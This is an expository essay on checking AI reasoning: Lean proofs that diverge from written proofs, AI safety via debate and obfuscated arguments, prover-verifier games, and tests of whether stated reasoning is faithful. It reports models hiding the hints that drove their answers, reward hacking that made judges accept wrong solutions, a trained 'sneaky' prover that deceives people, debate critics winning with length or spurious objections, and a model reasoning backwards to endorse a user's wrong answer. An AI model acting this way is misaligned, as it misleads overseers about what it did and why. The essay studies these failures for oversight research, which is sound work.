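Even if the formal statement is exactly right, Lean's acceptance of a proof does not mean that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra received a written proof that relied on two false claims. The first was that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The second was that both factors are at least zero, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

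They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Both of these factors are at least zero, so the theorem is true. If the written proof appeared next to a message that Lean had verified it, a reader might believe that Lean had checked the incorrect factorisation in the written proof.

The model did what was needed for Lean to accept its proof. A system that turns a written proof into Lean usually tries a version, reads the error messages and revises until Lean accepts the result. This procedure doesn't test whether the accepted proof uses the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from it.

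A model may also replace a correct argument with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues asked for a Lean version of a proof that the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero when the matrix A is symmetric. In a symmetric matrix, the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, then adds the squares of the diagonal entries. The Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of all the original entries.

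For the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere,

| | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | 3² + (−1)² | 10 |
| Lean proof | 1² + 2² + 2² + 1² | 10 |

Both arguments are valid, but Lean has checked only the second.

The same thing happened with a far more important proof. In 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published a long written proof and a Lean proof. The theorem is proved. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that there seems to be little doubt about the result, though they find the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean did not verify the written proof, because the two proofs differ, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

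One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in the lemma about a function F of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The lemma finds another function, φ, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F, and limits how large φ and its derivatives can be. To limit the first m derivatives of φ, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

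The paper gets the number 4 by writing F as a sum of waves:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most a constant divided by (1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Solving for φ can multiply that size by up to a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives can multiply it by a further (1 + |k|)ᵐ or so.
4. This leaves a constant divided by (1 + |k|)³.

Each k is a pair of whole numbers, and the number of pairs at distance about r from zero is proportional to r. The waves at that distance therefore contribute about r/r³ = 1/r², and these contributions have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a sum with a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative of F.

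The paper's reasoning appears sound here, but the Lean theorem does not establish the paper's estimate. The Lean version is weaker because a function can have small fourth derivatives and very large fifth ones. For a wave that repeats 1,000 times across the pattern, each additional derivative is about 6,283 times as large as the one before. The weaker estimate does not affect the final theorem, since F has derivatives of every order and the rest of the Lean proof works with that estimate. The difference would matter to a mathematician who used the paper's lemma elsewhere and assumed that Lean had checked it.

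Bastounis and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between the paper and the Lean version in an estimate involving pressure. The paper bounds an integral using one measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean version also uses a measure of how quickly that difference varies from place to place, so it does not imply the paper's estimate. The Lean proof also replaces a theorem that the paper cites from the literature with an easier result.

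GPT-6 Astra helped identify both differences. Bastounis and colleagues then examined the papers and code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the written and formal proofs in OpenAI's October release also "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

One remedy would be to discard the written proof and have a model translate the Lean proof into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would have to check this translation too. They are right, but checking it might be easier in practice, since the model would start from a proof known to be correct and could link each paragraph to the Lean code it describes. If the translation contained a mistake, the proof would still be correct, and the reader could use the code to fix the explanation.

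### Whether a program could always translate correctly

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text correctly. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

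The algebra is trivial, but s may not exist. The table shows two cases with two unknowns.

| Equation | When it has a solution | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² − n = 0 | For n = 0, 1 and 2, but not for n = 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 | For every n, with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 | Does not exist | Does not exist |

On Bastounis and colleagues' account, a translator should translate the remark in the first case and refuse in the second. To do this for every polynomial, it would have to decide whether s exists. They prove that this is impossible when there are at least nine unknowns, and the argument runs as follows:

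1. Polynomial equations can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n.
2. For that equation, s exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. A translator that could always tell whether s exists could therefore tell whether any program stops on every input.
4. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always decide whether another program stops on even a single input. The question about every input is harder still. Suppose someone had a magic device that answered Turing's question. They could try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stopped on all of them, they would never finish asking.

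The proof shows that no cleverer use of the device would help. Bastounis and colleagues then construct more complicated definitions that remain undecidable even with more powerful devices. This is what they mean by calling accurate translation "harder than any computational problem".

Lean can accept a remark about a number that doesn't exist, because its usual operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. In the second case in the table, a model could use this operation to define s. Then s would be 0 and r would be 1, and the remark would become 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which is true. Lean's algebra tactic proves the identity for any r, however the author defined it. The code compiles without any warning that the author's definition has failed.

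The default value is a practical danger, but the impossibility result applies only to a translator that must give a correct verdict on every possible text. A translator that could sometimes answer "I don't know" would avoid this limit, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would have to do this. The result also doesn't show how often real texts contain such definitions. An author who introduces "the smallest n such that" normally first proves that such an n exists. Models could detect the errors that Browning and colleagues found, and people could correct them, so those errors had nothing to do with undecidability.

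People face the same limit. No mathematician has a method that can decide, for every polynomial, whether s exists, and if a computer could in principle carry out all human reasoning, nobody ever will have one. Mathematicians still read one another's work, because a reader who can't tell whether s exists can ask the author for a proof.

A translator also may not have to decide whether s exists. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem is a well-formed Lean statement, and a translator can translate a false claim accurately without knowing it is false. In 1905 Bertrand Russell proposed reading "the present King of France is bald" as a claim that there is exactly one such king and that he is bald, which makes the sentence false instead of meaningless. A translator could treat the textbook remark the same way and write that a smallest n exists and that the identity holds for the resulting r.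 Lean would then accept a proof of the remark only if it included a proof that s exists.

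## Judging arguments too long for the judge to follow

Checking every step, whether by reading or with Lean, works only if someone can write out the whole argument in a form the checker can handle. A claim that a large program is free of bugs, or that the published evidence supports a drug, may rest on more steps than any judge could read. The judge can still question whoever makes the claim, or let a rival attack it. Computer scientists have studied such questioning since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs.

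### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power questions a prover that has far more but may be lying. The method needs two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the judge.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can convince the judge, whatever it says, except with a small probability.

Completeness limits false rejections, and soundness limits false acceptances.

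For example, two maps each show 50 towns joined by roads. The prover claims that they show different road networks, meaning that no renaming of the towns would turn one network into the other. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to rename 50 towns, so the judge can't try them all. Instead, the judge does this:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the maps.
2. Rename its towns at random, redraw it and show it to the prover.
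3. Ask which map it came from, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn map could equally well have come from either, so a lying prover, however capable, has to guess and is right half the time. Its chance of passing is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty.

After twenty correct answers, the judge has excellent grounds for accepting the claim but still doesn't know how the networks differ. The grounds are a track record, as in reliabilism, but the error rate follows from the rules of the test rather than from past cases. Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take impossibly long.

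### Two models and one small question

Most questions people ask an AI have no such test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other, with a human deciding which gave the most true and useful information. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of choosing where to travel, where two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's.

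The debaters can narrow a disagreement about a long argument to a disagreement about a single step. Suppose one model defends an argument of 1,024 steps, and a second model, the critic, can locate the one false step. The critic identifies which half contains the false step, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge has to check only that.

In a debate about software, the critic might say that a program gives the wrong result, then blame one function, and then one line that relies on an outside library. The two models may end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

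The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. There is some reason to believe this, since a critic needs to expose only one flaw in an argument that a liar has to defend in full. The judge also has little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation of s elementary operations, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

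The original theory of debate assumed that both models had unlimited computing power, so the critic could always find the false step in an argument. A real critic may not be able to find it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

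Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is flawed. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. A critic who knows where the flaw is could lead the judge to it in about ten rounds, by splitting the argument in half each round and picking the half that contains the flaw. A critic who knows only that the conclusion is false has to guess which half to pick each time, which is no better than checking a single step at random.

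Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because being able to would amount to factoring the number, which is far too hard for either side.

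They doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments worried them more. For every question they had been studying, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Before long the debater either is defending a true claim or has several false ones to build on.

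Honest arguments can look as fragile as obfuscated ones. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in an obfuscated one.

An exact definition of a valid step would let a judge recognise a bad step on sight, but someone would still have to find that step in an argument too long for the judge to follow. Writing out every step for a program to check also fails if the argument is long enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version another AI could judge is short.

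### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that an honest critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits that part further. At the end, a human judges one small claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it scores in proportion to the size of that error. It also scores if the estimator's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the next.

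Suppose the prover defends the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, splitting it into ten parts each time:

1. The estimator says that the conclusion is unsupported, but that each of the ten parts has a 90% chance of being sound. These figures are consistent, just as every lottery ticket will probably lose although one must win.
2. The prover picks a part and splits it into ten. The estimator gives each a 99% chance.
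3. The prover picks one of these and splits it into ten single steps. The estimator gives each a 99.9% chance.
4. The judge looks at the step the prover picks and almost certainly finds it correct. The estimator's figure was off by 0.1 of a percentage point, so the prover scores next to nothing.

A prover that knew where the flaw was could do better by picking parts it knew to be sound. The proof therefore gives the estimator somewhat more computing power than the prover, so the estimator can exploit anything the prover can work out.

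But a dishonest estimator can give the same figures for a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps are correct and the conclusion needs every one, the estimator can still give 99.9% for each and call the conclusion false. Its individual figures are almost right, so the honest prover also scores almost nothing. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

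The table gives ρ for three arguments with 99 parts. In the first two, a claim counts as established if most of 99 studies support it.

| Argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the argument has just enough to overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 studies support the claim | 17 of the 66 | About 4 | 26% |
| 50 studies support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
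| A proof that needs all 99 steps | 1 of the 99 | 99 | 1% |

This kind of debate therefore works well for conclusions with plenty of evidence to spare, but badly for mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the rest. When an argument is fragile, the protocol can fail to reward a prover who is right, but an honest estimator can still hold down the average score of a prover who is wrong.

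Nobody has shown that the questions people most want answered have stable arguments. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists, since the procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. The bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

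### What an exact rule would allow

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these limits. In its protocol, the critic calculates the fragility, ρ, of the prover's split and wins at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks one part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and doesn't need to know which parts are false. If the original claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part at each level.

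With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so 300 debates expose it about 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything without debate would mean checking 99³ = 970,299 small claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just the average one, and an honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the other side does.

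Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge for verdicts. With d levels, the number of verdicts it needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. For a fragile argument, that is close to checking everything, so better debating rules alone can't get rid of obfuscation.

The limit doesn't apply to interactive proofs in general, because their judge follows an exact rule and the protocol can exploit the rule's structure. Li and colleagues think this is implausible with a human judge, because someone would need to "read the code" behind the person's judgement. In both protocols, an exact rule specifies how the parts support the whole, but the human only recognises whether the last small claim is true. A full definition of a good justification would therefore be more useful here than agreement about individual verdicts, because a protocol could use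 the definition itself.

### Debate with human judges

In experiments before 2025, debate tended to help the judge when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when everyone had the same information.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read three rounds of debate and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions.

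| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

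The gain for people is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, and the people who heard only one side started at about that level, so the debate group may have started low partly by chance. Its final score is still 9 points above the other group's. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, 62.5% of their decisions were right, but discussing the debate among themselves didn't improve their accuracy.

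The judges had no definition of a good argument and chose the statement they believed. Their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

A judge who relies on recognising good arguments may also be swayed by things that don't make an argument good. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a strong first impression to sway the judge. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at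 least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so this difference may exist only because the two stories in which that side spoke first were easier.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit criteria, such as whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each side has answered the other's objections. They did not test this, and people who attend to evidence may simply be better at solving mysteries.

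### Debate with weaker models as judges

Developers would like a weaker model to judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The baseline was a judge that saw only the proposer's side. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones.

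| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit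 came from a single criticism.

The tasks define a right answer exactly, since a program must pass its tests and a puzzle grid must match the solution. The judge had no comparable rule for a good argument, but the critic's objection could point it to something it could check. If the critic found an input on which the program failed, the judge could conclude that the program was wrong without having to define a good argument.

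Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style maths problems and also served as the critic, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite assigned the rewards. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

The critic helped more later in training. Without it, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

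Debate could also mislead the judge. In early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, right or wrong, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment ruled only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning could still earn full reward.

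### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

A developer can also train the model to give reasons that a weaker judge can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They found that rewarding only correct answers could make solutions harder for people to check. Their remedy was a game between a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover, which played two roles:

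1. The verifier learns from solutions marked with an answer key to predict whether a solution's answer is right.
2. In its helpful role, the prover earns rewards for right answers that the verifier finds convincing. In its sneaky role, it earns rewards for wrong answers that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

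The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although only a small model had checked solutions during training. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

The verifier learned to recognise good solutions from examples, without a rule defining them. But Kirchner and colleagues defined the goal exactly, using the two conditions for interactive proofs. The helpful prover must always be right and convince the verifier, and no comparable prover may be able to convince it of a wrong answer. This avoids part of Socrates' objection to defining a thing by who approves of it, because the verifier's approval counts only if it can't be obtained for wrong answers. The definition still treats a solution as correct based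 on its final answer alone.

Kirchner and colleagues' model, trained to write readable solutions, reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained only for correct answers reached 80%. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid it by separating solving from explaining. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. A sneaky translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

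| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison may be unfair because the ordinary game's model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the new solutions easier to check. The translator is also rewarded for keeping the answer and convincing the verifier, not for following the solver's method, so it could replace the solver's reasoning with a tidier argument for the same answer. A reader who approved that argument would not learn how the solver had reached the answer.

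## Checking that the stated reasons produced the answer

A model can give a sound argument that played no part in finding its answer, as Kim and Lee's translator may have done. People do something similar when they decide on a whim and then offer a respectable reason. Conee and Feldman would not call a belief reached this way well-founded, but philosophers disagree about what it takes to base a belief on a reason.

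### Having a reason and using it

A person's belief has propositional justification if they have good reasons for it. It has doxastic justification if they also hold it because of those reasons and use them properly. For example, suppose a doctor has a scan that shows a broken leg, but believes the leg is broken only because a horoscope warned of an accident. The scan gives the belief propositional justification, but the belief lacks doxastic justification because it rests on the horoscope. The link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it is called the basing relation.

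A person can also base a belief on good reasons but reason badly from them. In 2010 the philosopher John Turri described two jurors who both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim and left fingerprints on the weapon. One sees that this evidence makes guilt very likely. The other believes this only because of a pattern in some tea leaves. Both base their verdict on the evidence, but only the first juror's belief is doxastically justified.

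On the simplest account of basing, a person holds a belief for a reason if the reason causes the belief. In Alvin Plantinga's counterexample, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, spills hot tea on his leg in surprise and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing it. A causal account therefore has to specify which kinds of cause count, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

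Keith Lehrer denied in 1971 that the cause of a belief matters at all. In his example, a lawyer believes that a client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the client's innocence, though only faith in the cards sustains the lawyer's belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows that the client is innocent. Critics reply that the lawyer would have been just as certain if the client had been guilty and the cards had come out the same way.

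Each side is partly right. The lawyer's argument gives a judge good reason to acquit, but an innocent person looking for a lawyer would still have good reason to choose someone else.

### Whether the real cause matters for AI

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, take a position close to the judge's. They distinguish a motivating reason, which explains why someone acted, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. Justifying an AI's decision requires only normative reasons, not the motivating reasons needed to explain it. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain how it works.

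Babic and colleagues criticise programs that explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to it afterwards. Suppose a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. A program called LIME builds a simple formula that would also have refused him, and the bank can then tell him which of his details counted most in that formula. Another applicant would get a different formula. Babic and colleagues compare each formula to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. They say such programs are presented as giving motivating reasons, which are the ones that produced the decision, but give at most normative reasons, which are ones that would justify it.

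Two comparisons support their view that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because clinical trials and regulators give them grounds to trust it. An American appeals judge checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made a legal error, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives.

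Courts check whether stated reasons are the real ones when they suspect bias. American lawyers can reject some potential jurors without explanation, though not because of race. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors gave race-neutral reasons for rejecting black jurors. The Supreme Court observed that the prosecutors had accepted white jurors to whom the same reasons applied, and concluded that the reasons were a pretext.

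An example from Babic and colleagues also shows why the real cause can matter. They imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it. But when the algorithm passed over a sports-car driver, someone could often justify the decision without mentioning the car, by giving a good reason such as that another patient was sicker.

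Babic and colleagues could reply that this algorithm isn't justifiable, because they judge a system by how it distributes benefits and harms, and an audit would reveal the unfair pattern. But the audit would have to be very large. If one patient in 500 drives such a car, 10,000 decisions would include about 20 of these drivers. If half of them would otherwise have received an organ, the rule reduces the expected number of recipients among them from 10 to 9, a difference far too small to notice.

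Knowing the real cause also matters for predicting the next case. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Patients with high costs are often very ill, so a doctor could have defended many of its choices on medical grounds. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. Someone could have predicted this from knowing that the algorithm ranked patients by cost, but not from sound medical reasons for its choices alone.

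### Ways to test for the real cause

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can't tell this from the text alone, so they change something and observe the effect, or examine the network itself. The table applies their main tests to the earlier example, in which an AI system replies that a 32-tonne lorry may cross a bridge because the limit is 40 tonnes.

| Test | What the tester does | Evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful |
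|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds to the question that the depot manager thinks the lorry can't cross | The answer changes to "no", but the reasoning doesn't mention the manager |
| Editing | Changes the limit in the model's written reasoning to 30 tonnes | The answer is still "yes" |
| Prediction | Asks about a 45-tonne lorry | The answer is still "yes" |
| Tracing | Looks inside the network for the computation behind the answer | The weight limit plays no part in it |

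### Giving the model a hint

Psychologists tried a version of the first test on people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked shoppers why they had chosen a pair, none mentioned its position.

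Miles Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often, and their explanations gave other reasons for the choice.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a larger experiment of this kind on two models that write out their reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. In others, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer from that system, and left it free to use the information or not. Some hints pointed to a wrong answer.

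A hint test has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint. Suppose a model first answers A to many four-option questions, and the hint favours C. After the hint, 120 answers change to C, 20 to B and 20 to D. Since the hint didn't favour B or D, about 20 of the changes to C were probably chance too, which leaves about 100 that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 25 of those, the rate is 25%.

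In Anthropic's experiment, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Unfaithful reasoning was substantially longer on average than faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Unfaithful reasoning was also more common on harder questions.

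The researchers then rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model was asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer. The hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. A reader who knows some medicine could reject that argument. If the hint had pointed to obesity, the reader might have accepted a sound argument without learning that the model was following the hint.

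The test covers only influences that researchers inserted, so a 25% rate doesn't mean that 25% of a model's ordinary reasoning is faithful. A model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of what it did. The rate also depends on who judges whether a passage mentions the hint. Anthropic adds that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down more of the reasoning it uses.

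The researchers tested that idea by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, where written reasoning is more useful. Faithfulness improved at first but then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, so rewarding right answers was not enough to make the model disclose what influenced it.

### Editing or cutting the reasoning

A second test checks whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. In experiments published in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer. If the answer depends on the reasoning, inserting a mistake should often change the answer. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended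 on it less.

An unchanged answer has more than one possible explanation. In the bridge example, a model whose reasoning now gives the limit as 30 tonnes might reread the inspection report and correct the figure to 40, which would leave the answer the same. Or the model might have worked out the answer before writing anything, using the method that the written steps describe. The steps would then have no effect on the answer, but they could still describe the right method.

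A changed answer is also hard to interpret because, as Plantinga's example illustrates, text can affect an answer without serving as a reason for it. The mismatched steps that helped Stechly and colleagues' models solve mazes evidently helped through something other than their content. A tester can partly separate these effects with a specific edit. If the tester changes the limit to 30 tonnes and the model then refuses a 32-tonne lorry but allows a 28-tonne one, the model is probably using the number.

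### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute that does nearly the same computation in pieces that are easier to interpret. They then mapped which pieces affected which others, and suppressed some of them in the original network to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

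The network added the numbers along two paths:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum and put it at about 92.
2. The other path worked out the last digit exactly. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5.
3. The network combined the results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95.

This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, in which 6 + 9 is 15, the 1 carries over, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. That correctly justifies 95, and a checker would be right to accept it, but the model didn't get the answer that way. It had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and had learned to add separately during training.

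This example also shows a limit of the prediction test. The schoolbook method predicts every correct answer the model gives, so only the model's mistakes could show that it uses another method. Forgetting to carry can cause a mistake only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, while a bad estimate can cause one in any sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found a more troubling case when they gave the same model a harder calculation. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. In the traced computation, it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78 and the right answer is 3.

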